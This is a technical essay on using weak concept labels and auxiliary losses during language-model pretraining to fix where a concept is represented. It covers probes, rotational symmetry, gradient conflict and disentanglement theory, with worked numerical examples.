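# Shaping Where Concepts Live in a Neural Network with Weak Labels During Pretraining

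## What it means for a concept to have a place in a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes on examples until the function performs some task well. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of a text. A model that does this well also comes to register many properties that a person would recognise, called concepts, such as that a passage mentions the colour red or that its tone is formal. Training on the task alone does not determine where in the network a concept will end up, so people who want to detect or remove it have to look for it afterwards. They could instead try to choose the place in advance by supplying labels for the concept during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Careful labels for a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much, and cheap ones contain mistakes. The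 question is whether a few noisy labels can determine where a network stores a concept without making the network worse at its task.

### Activations, directions and probes

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of d numbers is also a vector in a d-dimensional space, so it has a length and makes angles with other vectors. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep one vector for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. An MLP consists of many small units called neurons. *Returning to the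 Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream.

A place in such a space usually means a direction, a vector v of length one. The dot product z·v gives the component of an activation z along v, and a concept is linear if this number alone is enough to tell whether the concept is present. To test whether activations carry information about a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that typically computes w·z + b and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

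Knowing the direction makes a simple intervention possible. To suppress a concept while the model runs, one subtracts the component along v:

z′ = z − (z·v)v

With z = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6, so z′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). The component along v is now zero, and the perpendicular component is unchanged. The vector's length has fallen from 1 to 0.8. If the network rescales its activations to length 1, (0, 0.8) becomes (0, 1), which enlarges the remaining component. The formula removes the whole concept only if v held the whole concept, which concept erasure tests are meant to check.

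Real activations represent more concepts than this example. A d-dimensional space has only d perpendicular directions, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic proposed it as one possible reason why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In a small language model, they found one neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition causes interference between concepts. If the directions for "red" and "formal tone" have a dot product of 0.1, a formal passage also weakly activates the "red" direction, and suppressing "red" slightly reduces "formal tone".

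The number of concepts a network can store in a given number of dimensions depends on how they are read out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the network embeds concepts as directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. It cites a classical result from compressed sensing that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice if only k out of m concepts are present at once and the decoder may be non-linear. For a million concepts of which a hundred occur together, this is about 920 dimensions, before a constant factor. Probes and projections are linear, so the result does not guarantee that they can recover the concepts from that many dimensions.

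Some researchers doubt that superposition is as common as this literature assumes. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that the standard examples from image models came from architectural faults and weak tools. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues more narrowly that a well-trained model near its full capacity has little superposition in its MLP neurons but has something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. On that view, reserving a direction in the residual stream uses space that is already scarce.

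### Why ordinary training leaves the place open

Suppose a network has a hidden layer without a nonlinearity, h = Ax, and an output y = Bh. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so QᵀQ is the identity. If we replace A with QA and B with BQᵀ, the hidden vector becomes Qh, but the output is still BQᵀQAx = BAx. The training loss depends only on the output, so it is the same for every Q.

In the projection example, a rotation that sends the concept's direction v = (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) also sends the activation z = (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.28, 0.96). If the next layer reads the original z with the weights (2, 1), the result is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The same rotation turns those weights into (0.4, 2.2), and the result is still 0.4 × (−0.28) + 2.2 × 0.96 = 2.0. The activation's component along the concept's direction also stays at 0.6. But that direction now spans both axes instead of lying along the first, so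 the first coordinate no longer gives the component and is −0.28 instead. In d dimensions there are d(d − 1)/2 independent ways to rotate, which is more than 800,000 for a residual stream of 1,280 numbers.

Some parts of a real transformer depend on the choice of coordinate axes, which weakens this freedom. One is the elementwise nonlinearity inside each MLP. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves (0.6, 0.8) alone but turns the rotated (−0.28, 0.96) into (0, 0.96), and no rotation turns that back into (0.6, 0.8). This makes individual neurons more natural units than arbitrary directions among them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those that dedicated decomposition tools produce. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports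 that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model at each step raised its loss by only 2.9%.

This constraint doesn't apply to the residual stream, because the nonlinearity sits between the matrix that reads from the stream and the matrix that writes back to it. One can therefore rotate the output of one component and undo the rotation in the next without changing the function the model computes. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, relies on this property.

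Normalisation slightly complicates rotating the stream. Transformers rescale the stream before each block. The widely used RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which no rotation alters, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so the result depends on the choice of axes. *QuaRot* (2024) first folds these gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which rotating the stream leaves the model's output unchanged. LayerNorm, an alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction whose coordinates are all equal, though one can also rewrite the model to remove that step. Both rewrites apply to a finished model, however, and during training each coordinate still has its own gain parameter.

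The larger effect comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why a few coordinates of the stream take extreme values, even though concepts in random directions should spread over all of them. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers. The outliers remained when the researchers replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes. Randomly rotating all the weights of that modified model barely changed its loss, and models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers learned as well as the original. Transformers evidently do not need the axes, so the researchers suspected that the outliers came from Adam, the standard optimiser, which scales each weight's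 step by running statistics of that weight's gradient.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows with the share of extreme values. It passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under stochastic gradient descent. The model is tiny, but only the optimizer differed between the two runs. Giving up Adam to restore the symmetry would be impractical, because Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth of the steps.

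Adam thus gives the axes a role but doesn't assign particular concepts to them, so a concept's place is still an accident of the training run. If a trained network represents a concept along some direction u, a rotation can take u to any other direction v, and the rotated network performs identically. In principle, then, fixing the place of one linear concept need not reduce capability. An anchor loss, which pulls the activations of labelled examples toward a direction chosen in advance, would only have to select one of many equally good solutions. But rotations preserve angles, so if a network would by itself put two concepts 60 degrees apart, no rotation can place them on perpendicular axes. A rotation also can't merge several directions into one if the network spreads a concept across them.

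### Searching for a concept after training

Researchers usually leave the location of concepts to training and find them afterwards. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers that take this approach to control a model's behaviour. Much of that work begins by contrasting inputs. To obtain a concept activation vector, researchers collect activations for examples with and without the concept, fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. A simpler method is to take the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Wehner and colleagues give the example of prompting a model to be honest and then to lie, and using the difference between its activations as a direction for honesty.

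Other methods start from the outputs and use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the desired answer more likely when added to the activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a much wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Each unit has its own direction, and someone then has to work out which concept, if any, that direction corresponds to. Researchers at Anthropic applied this technique to the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The company's interpretability team long focused mainly on decomposing whole models into interpretable parts, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has since shifted much of its effort to nearer-term safety problems.

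Directions found by such searches vary in quality. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that the effect of adding one to the residual stream varies greatly between behaviours and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. But even a direction that works well may be incomplete. For example, a network might store "red" twice, so that the activation is (1, 1) for red things and (0, 0) otherwise. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate is already perfect, so nothing in its training pushes it to use the second. Suppressing the direction (1, 0) would then leave the second coordinate, which still distinguishes red things from others. A difference of means would include both coordinates, since they shift together. But it would miss a copy that was +1 for red in English text and −1 for red in French, because the two cancel over a balanced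 sample, although a later layer with access to the language could still use that copy.

Real models show signs of this kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, because it recalls facts by several paths. Guda (2026) applied a single rotation at an early layer to scramble the part of the residual stream lying along a set of directions in which activations varied strongly between prompts. The rotation turned that part of the activation by more than 90 degrees, but in dense models (those that use all their weights on every token) it had returned to within about a degree of its original orientation by the second-to-last layer. Enough information must have survived elsewhere to rebuild it. Neither experiment followed a single labelled concept,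 so they do not show how many copies of "red" a model keeps, but they show why finding one good direction is weak evidence that there is no other. Using labels during training raises a similar difficulty, because they might gather the concept into the chosen direction or merely add another copy there.

### Whether concepts are directions

All this assumes that a concept's place in a network is a direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalises the hypothesis in two ways using counterfactuals, which compare cases that differ only in the concept. The paper proves that one version connects to linear probing and the other to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. People who use the hypothesis often also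 assume that moving further along a direction means more of the concept, and that the sum of two directions represents both concepts together.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt used gradient descent on common language models to find a single direction v₁ and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding v₁ at each strength steers the model toward a different task. One of the tasks was to write answers that a judging model rates as negative in sentiment. If strength along a direction measured the intensity of one concept, increasing it would intensify that concept, but here it switches the model to a different task. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third task.

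The architecture allows for such behaviour. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why adding a vector v halfway up does not simply add v to the final result. Every later layer passes the altered stream through its normalisation and nonlinearities, so its own contribution changes as well.

One could object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, since they come from an optimiser set up to find odd cases, and that a difference of means would have been a more natural choice. Hewitt replies that averages in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, that vectors from gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who wants to rely on naturalness should define it. This seems fair, but it leaves open how often such cases arise when no one is looking for them. The experiments also don't show that every direction behaves this way.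 Hewitt cites Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* for the distinction between a strong claim, that all features are linear, and a weak one, that some are. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but rejects relying on that.

In a plan to fix a direction for a concept, labels can influence where the activations of labelled examples lie, but later layers determine what effect those activations have. A direction that represents "red" at the strengths that occur in training may have a quite different effect at four times the strength, and suppressing two fixed directions at once may have effects that suppressing either alone does not. Whoever fixes a direction therefore needs to measure the range of strengths along it and judge any intervention by the model's behaviour within that range. Suppression is probably safer here than steering. If the plan has worked,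 activations already have no component along v whenever the concept is absent, whereas adding a large vector can produce activations that never occurred in training. Hewitt searched in models that had not been trained to reserve a direction for one purpose. Later layers that learn alongside a fixed direction from the start might respond to it more regularly, but this would need testing.

### Defects in labels

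Weak supervision is training with labels that are few, coarse or partly wrong. Suppose the concept is the colour red, and a program labels passages by searching for the word "red". It will miss "She parked the scarlet car by the gate", which should have the label, and it will wrongly label "The bakery ended the year in the red", which is about debt. A coarse label is correct for the passage but does not mark which tokens carry the concept. For example, the program might label a 200-token description of a street in which only the three words "a red door" refer to the colour.

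The harm from a missing label depends on how a method treats unlabelled examples. If it treats them as "unknown", the scarlet car has no influence on where red goes, but if it treats them as "not red", training pushes the scarlet car away from the direction it should share. Coarse labels are harmless to a method that works on whole passages, but a transformer's residual stream has a separate vector for every token. Copying the street's label to each of them produces, at one token per word, 197 false labels and 3 true ones. That count is slightly oversimplified, because attention carries information forward and the tokens after "a red door" may rightly hold some trace of it.

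A set of labels can also be mostly correct but miss most of the passages that have the concept. If a corpus has 10,000 passages about red things and a labeller marks 500 passages, 450 of them correctly, then 10% of the labels are false and 95.5% of the passages about red things have no label.

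## How an extra training loss reshapes shared representations

Labels can influence where a network stores a concept only by changing the updates that training makes to its weights. The usual way to arrange this is an auxiliary loss, a term that scores the network on something besides its task. With several such terms the full objective is

L = L_task + Σⱼ λⱼLⱼ

where the weight λⱼ sets how much term j counts. For the concept "red", the extra term could be the error of a small classifier, called an auxiliary head, that reads a hidden layer and predicts each passage's label. The head and the network train together, and developers can throw the head away afterwards.

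The sign of the extra loss's weight, λ, matters as well as its size. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) trained a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, and added a loss term that measured how strongly the model's attention linked grammatically related words. A negative λ promoted these links and a positive λ suppressed them. But the term counted only the strongest link anywhere in the network, so it did not determine which part would learn the grammar.

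### One step through a shared layer

Suppose a layer computes h = Wx from its input x, and both losses depend on h. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to h, which points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let a be the gradient of the auxiliary loss. The gradient of the total is g + λa, so a training step of size η changes W to W − η(g + λa)xᵀ. If x has length 1, the same input now produces

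h′ = h − η(g + λa)

The step also moves the hidden vectors of other inputs. If a second input has a dot product of 0.5 with x, its hidden vector moves half as far as x's in the same direction, whether or not it has a label. Training on one labelled red passage can therefore also move the vectors of similar unlabelled passages, including some that are similar for reasons unrelated to colour.

An auxiliary head with trainable weights makes "red" readable from a particular layer but doesn't determine which direction in that layer represents it. If h is rotated, the head and the next layer can both adjust their weights to compensate, leaving both losses unchanged. The auxiliary loss can fix the direction only if it refers to a vector v that training cannot change. One such loss is 1 − cos(h, v), which is zero only when h points along v.

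### When the two gradients conflict

Suppose the task gradient is g = (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is a = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is −0.6, so they conflict. The combined gradient g + λa is (1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ). For a small step, the task loss changes by −η times the dot product of g and the combined gradient, or −η(1 − 0.6λ), so it falls only if λ is below about 1.67. The auxiliary loss changes by −η(λ − 0.6), so it falls only if λ is above 0.6. Between these limits, one step lowers both losses, though it lowers the task loss less than a step on the task alone would. These limits hold for plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling shifts them.

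An auxiliary loss can conflict with the main loss on one training step without leaving the main loss higher at the end of training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². At θ = −20 both gradients push θ upward, but at θ = 5 they push in opposite directions. The weighted sum (θ − 10)² + λθ² has its minimum at θ = 10/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 training ends at θ = 5, where the main loss is 25, and with λ = 0.1 it ends near 9.1, where the main loss is 0.83. The main loss stays above its minimum here because the two losses have no minimum in common. If the main loss did not depend on a second parameter, an auxiliary loss could change that parameter without raising the main loss. Rotations of a hidden layer give an auxiliary loss the same freedom.

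To block harmful auxiliary losses, Du and colleagues drop the auxiliary gradient at any step where its cosine with the main-task gradient is negative. They prove that training with small enough steps still converges on the main task. In one test, the main and auxiliary tasks were to recognise two different classes of image. When the classes were unrelated, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, ordinary joint training did worse than training on the main task alone. The rule eventually recovered the lost accuracy, but it began to block the auxiliary task only around step 15,000, partly because cosines estimated from small batches are noisy. *GTA* (2025) uses a similar rule to fine-tune language models with supervised and reinforcement learning at once, and keeps only the reinforcement-learning loss when the gradients conflict.

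Gating suits an auxiliary task whose only purpose is to help the main one. When the purpose is to put "red" in a chosen place, reducing the auxiliary loss is itself a goal, but the gate switches that loss off whenever its gradient conflicts with the main task's. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCGrad, which removes only the conflicting part. When two gradients conflict, it subtracts from each its component along the other. In the example, g becomes (0.64, 0.48) and a becomes (0, 0.8). The table gives the change in each loss after a small step, in multiples of η.

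| Rule | λ | Combined gradient | Task loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 | (0.70, 0.40) | −0.70 | +0.10 |
| Plain sum | 1 | (0.40, 0.80) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Plain sum | 2 | (−0.20, 1.60) | +0.20 | −1.40 |
| Gate | any | (1, 0) | −1.00 | +0.60 |
| PCGrad | 1 | (0.64, 1.28) | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| PCGrad | 2 | (0.64, 2.08) | −0.64 | −1.28 |

At λ = 1, PCGrad's step is the plain sum multiplied by 1.6, which explains its apparent advantage on both losses. The two rules give the same direction whenever conflicting gradients have equal length, and Adam would largely cancel a constant scaling factor. Their directions differ at λ = 2, where the weighted auxiliary gradient is twice as long as the task gradient. This fits Yu and colleagues' account, in which conflict does harm when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves so sharply that a step lowers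 the dominant task's loss less, and raises the other's more, than expected from the gradients. They report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, later compared PCGrad and several similar methods with the plain sum of losses, giving all of them the same standard regularisation. No method consistently beat the sum. Most of them also need a separate gradient for every loss, so the computation they require grows with the number of losses, which would matter to anyone supervising hundreds of concepts. The tests covered only image classification and reinforcement learning, so the result may not hold for language models, but it makes a plain sum with a well-tuned λ the sensible place to start.

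The weight can also change during training. One method in that comparison keeps every weighted loss near 1, so a loss that has fallen to 0.01 gets a weight of 100. This keeps up the pressure on a concept that is already nearly in place. Other schedules let the pressure fade, and some experiments on anchoring concepts in autoencoders vary the weight during the run.

### Which layer to supervise

The layer an auxiliary loss is attached to is also part of a concept's location. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2014), Lee, Xie and colleagues attached a classifier to every hidden layer of an image network and trained each one to predict the final label. Each extra loss counted only while it was above a threshold, and in some experiments its weight also decayed. On handwritten digits, the test error fell from 0.50% to 0.39%, or 11 fewer errors in 10,000 images. Training error was 0.03% with and without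 the extra losses, so they improved accuracy only on new images. However, *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple classifiers carelessly can make very deep image networks less accurate.

In language tasks, the best layer for the extra loss seems to depend on what the labels describe. *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers* (Søgaard and Goldberg, 2016) found that part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, consistently helped more at the innermost layer than at the outermost. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) turned this idea into a general design for image networks that assigns each concept its own depth. By analogy, labels for colour words might work best at an early layer of a transformer, and labels for formal tone, which depends on many words together, at a later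 one.

Two recent pretraining papers found opposite patterns in the depth at which an extra loss helps. *SimReg* (2026) tested a loss on the similarity of token representations at different depths of a 1-billion-parameter language model. The loss gained almost nothing at intermediate layers, and applying it to the last layer alone was enough. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) divided models into blocks and let no gradient pass between them, so every block before the last learned only from its own auxiliary head. In a 400-million-parameter model with four blocks, heads that predicted the next token left the validation loss 0.075 nats above that of ordinary training (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). This gap fell to 0.062 when only the head at the first boundary also predicted the token after next, but rose to 0.086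 when the heads at all three boundaries did.

Moon and colleagues also found that the later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions. Each block learned to predict the next token by itself and did little to prepare useful features for the blocks after it. The experiment shows that a strong local loss encourages this when nothing opposes it. Ordinary auxiliary training should limit the effect, because the task gradient still reaches every layer. The result also suggests testing several layers for each concept, since neither early nor late layers are the right choice for every kind of loss.

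### Auxiliary losses on hidden states in current pretraining

Several current methods add such losses to next-token prediction to improve the model, not to set where a labelled concept is represented. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), for example, adds two weighted terms, one for predicting the next "concept" and one for fitting a codebook of concept vectors. These methods still show how capability changes when a second loss acts on hidden states from the start of training.

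Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, come closest to supervision with concept labels. They ran a sparse autoencoder on a small trained model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and selected the concepts that most influenced its prediction of each next token. These became labels for a new model, which learned to predict them from its hidden states through a linear head. The method then compresses the predicted concepts into one vector and inserts it into the sequence after the token's own vector. At 1.38 billion parameters, the new model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens, even though its labels came from a model about a tenth of its size. In shorter runs of 20 billion tokens, its average accuracy on five tasks was 49.7%, against 48.7% for the baseline. Because the linear head is also trained, the loss makes the concepts readable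 from the hidden states but does not fix which directions represent them.

*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supervises the last hidden state directly. At each position, a small projection head uses the last layer's output to predict the same model's early-layer vector for the next token. The loss is one minus the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 42.9 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for a baseline trained on the same number of tokens. Performance was best with λ around 1.

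Their ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model are more instructive for shaping hidden states. When the target was the early vector of the current token instead of the next one, the auxiliary loss fell to about 0.03, so the network met the extra objective almost perfectly, but its average on five benchmarks was 18.8, below the 21.1 of a model with no auxiliary loss. With the next token's early vector as the target, cosine loss gave an average of 23.6, while squared error gave 19.4 and made training diverge for a time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different lengths of vectors in early and late layers, which squared error penalises and cosine ignores. An anchor loss based on cosine similarity would avoid the same problem.

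### When supervision should act

A concept may be easier to place early in training, before the network has learned to represent it elsewhere. The best-known evidence that early training has lasting effects comes from Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained an image classifier on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones for 160 more epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times the normal error. In another experiment, they blurred the pictures for 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. The final error increased most when the blur began around epoch 30, and increased little or not at all when it began late in training.

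The network did recover from a period of training on upside-down pictures or permuted output labels once the pictures or labels were corrected. Replacing the pictures with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network learns from blurred pictures that fine detail does not exist, whereas it learns little about pictures from noise. This suggests that training with concept labels has to start early for simple, low-level properties, and that a late start may do less harm for abstract ones. The analogy is loose, however, because blurring removes information from the input whereas an auxiliary loss adds a training objective, and because language models usually see most of their data only once or a few times.

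A more direct view of language models comes from Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They followed 12 linguistic concepts, including parts of speech, named entities and word frequency, through 19 saved checkpoints of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At each layer and checkpoint they trained a probe to find the k directions that encode a concept. They then measured the share π of the squared length of the next-token loss gradient that lay along those directions. A random set of k directions in d dimensions would receive a share of k/d on average, so they computed

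log₂(π ÷ (k/d))

Concept Energy is this value minus the same value for a control probe, which learns arbitrary labels for words. If ten directions out of 1,000 (1%) receive 4% of the gradient, the first value is log₂(0.04/0.01) = 2. If the control probe's directions receive 2%, the second value is 1, so the Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1.

For the seven concepts that are classes, such as parts of speech, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, within the first 0.7% of the 143,000 training steps. The first clear peak came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But the point at which half of the total positive energy had accumulated came before that improvement for only 4 of the 12 in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some peaks came after the probe had stopped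 improving.

If these concepts are typical, labels introduced after the first percent of training will have to move a concept that is already in place. The repeated peaks are also a reason not to stop supervision early, since the task loss can become sensitive to the concept's directions again after supervision ends. Both inferences go beyond the measurements. Concept Energy records the size of the task gradient along a concept's directions but not its sign, so the gradient at a peak could help an auxiliary loss as easily as oppose it. Wang and colleagues also stress that the measure does not show whether the model uses the concept.

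The best time to start an intervention may also depend on whether the goal is a clean representation or robust behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they began removing and rephrasing harmful content in the training data. Starting earlier made safe and harmful examples easier to separate with linear probes, but starting after 20% or 60% of the tokens often gave the most robust behaviour under standard decoding. They changed the data rather than the loss, so an anchor loss might have different effects.

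Stopping supervision partway through training can test whether it has to continue. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) does this for multi-step reasoning. It supervises every intermediate step at first and later only the final answer, to see whether the stepwise mechanism persists. The same test for "red" would set λ to zero partway through pretraining and check at later checkpoints whether the concept has drifted from its direction.

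### Three ways to lose capability

A network trained with an auxiliary loss can end up worse at its task for three reasons, which require different baselines. The first is gradient conflict. To measure its effect, one trains a second model with the same architecture, data order and number of tokens but with λ = 0, and compares the two on held-out text. Repeating this at several values of λ shows whether the harm grows with λ, as it did in the example with two parabolas. A small gap may be noise, because two runs of the same recipe also differ. Moon and colleagues measured this variation at about 0.0025 nats. The benefit of their first-boundary loss was 0.013 nats at 400 million parameters, well above the noise, but only 0.004 at 125 million. Held-out loss alone isn't sufficient, since Zhang and colleagues' method left it almost unchanged while benchmark scores rose.

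The extra loss can also reduce the number of dimensions available to other concepts. If a direction holds only "red", other concepts cannot use it, even after the gradients stop conflicting. The comparison with λ = 0 includes this effect but cannot isolate it. Isolating it requires a third model, trained without labels, whose residual stream is narrower by the number of reserved dimensions. The gap between this model and the full-width λ = 0 model estimates the effect of losing those dimensions. It is probably an overestimate, since the narrow model must also fit "red" into the dimensions that remain. Reserving one direction in a stream of 1,280 dimensions takes up 0.08% of it, but reserving 1,000 perpendicular directions would leave only 280 dimensions for everything else.

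The third drawback is extra computation, and how much depends mostly on the auxiliary head. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, one transformer head that predicts the next token added 26% to the training computation of the 125-million-parameter model and 13% at 400 million. Most of this went into scoring every word in the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues' cosine loss doesn't require these scores and added about 2%. An anchor loss for one concept requires little more than a dot product for each supervised token. By contrast, *Telescopic Language Models* (2026), which trains a model to work when cut off at any depth, runs a second forward and backward pass at every training step.

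A fair baseline uses the same total computation, for example by training on more tokens. Many published comparisons match something else. Moon and colleagues match tokens, and their best four-block design used 48% more computation than ordinary training at 400 million parameters. Tack and colleagues match parameters, but their method inserts an extra vector for every token, so the later layers process a sequence twice as long, and the 21.5% saving in tokens is not an equal saving in computation. The extra vectors also add computation when the finished model runs, whereas a discarded head adds none after training. Steerling-8B, a language model trained with concept supervision throughout, provides some evidence of how the extra computation changes in much larger models.

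## Why some labels are needed, and how few suffice

Some labels are needed because training on unlabelled data cannot, in general, give each concept a place of its own. The proof comes from research on disentanglement in image models, which means representing separate factors of the data in separate coordinates. In experiments from the same research, about a hundred labelled images made a large difference.

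### Disentanglement and the variational autoencoder

The usual setting assumes that a few hidden numbers generate each image. For a picture of a single object, these factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) might be its size, colour and position. The assumed process draws each factor independently, so p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d), and then produces the image x from z. A representation r(x) is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate of r(x), with a different coordinate for each factor.

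Most unsupervised methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress an image and rebuild it. An encoder network maps x to a normal distribution q(z|x), with a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from a sample of that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior p(z), usually a set of independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. For a coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the coordinate carries no information. An output of μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.82 nats.

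The original VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE uses a larger value, which penalises information in the code more heavily, in the hope that the code with the lowest penalty will have one coordinate for each factor. Two other variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, directly penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions. Let z be a vector of factors with a density and at least two independent coordinates. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. If we treat f(z) as the factors instead, and have the generator undo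 f before it produces the image, the distribution of images stays the same. A representation that disentangles one set of factors entangles the other, and we cannot tell from unlabelled images which set is the true one.

The proof is short when the factors are standard normal. Let A be an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Then Az is normal with covariance AAᵀ = I, so its coordinates are again independent and standard normal. For example, if size s and colour c are the true factors, we can define

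a = 0.6s − 0.8c and b = −0.8s − 0.6c

The variables a and b each have variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. A decoder can compute s = 0.6a − 0.8b and c = −0.8a − 0.6b and draw the same picture, but changing the colour changes both a and b. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one to a standard normal variable, then applies A and converts back.

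This resembles the freedom to rotate a hidden layer, but it doesn't depend on the network. An optimiser that favours certain axes may make training settle on one solution, but nothing in the images ensures that this solution has separate coordinates for size and colour. The theorem covers arbitrary generators, so a particular method might still succeed on particular data, but it would need an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that happens to match how the data arose.

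### Testing the unsupervised methods

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out whether existing methods had suitable biases. They combined six VAE variants with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on seven sets of simple images, and scored each model with six metrics. One metric, the mutual information gap (MIG), takes the difference in how much information the two most informative coordinates carry about a factor, and divides it by the factor's entropy. For example, a factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best coordinate carries 1.5 bits about it and the next best carries 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. The final score is the average gap across all factors.

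The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a poor setting could outscore a good one by chance.

This would matter less if people could recognise good runs without labels, but quantities such as reconstruction error did not reliably indicate them. Settings also transferred poorly. When the researchers chose a setting by its score with one seed, a model with that setting and another seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same metric and data. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the metric also differed, which is not much better than chance.

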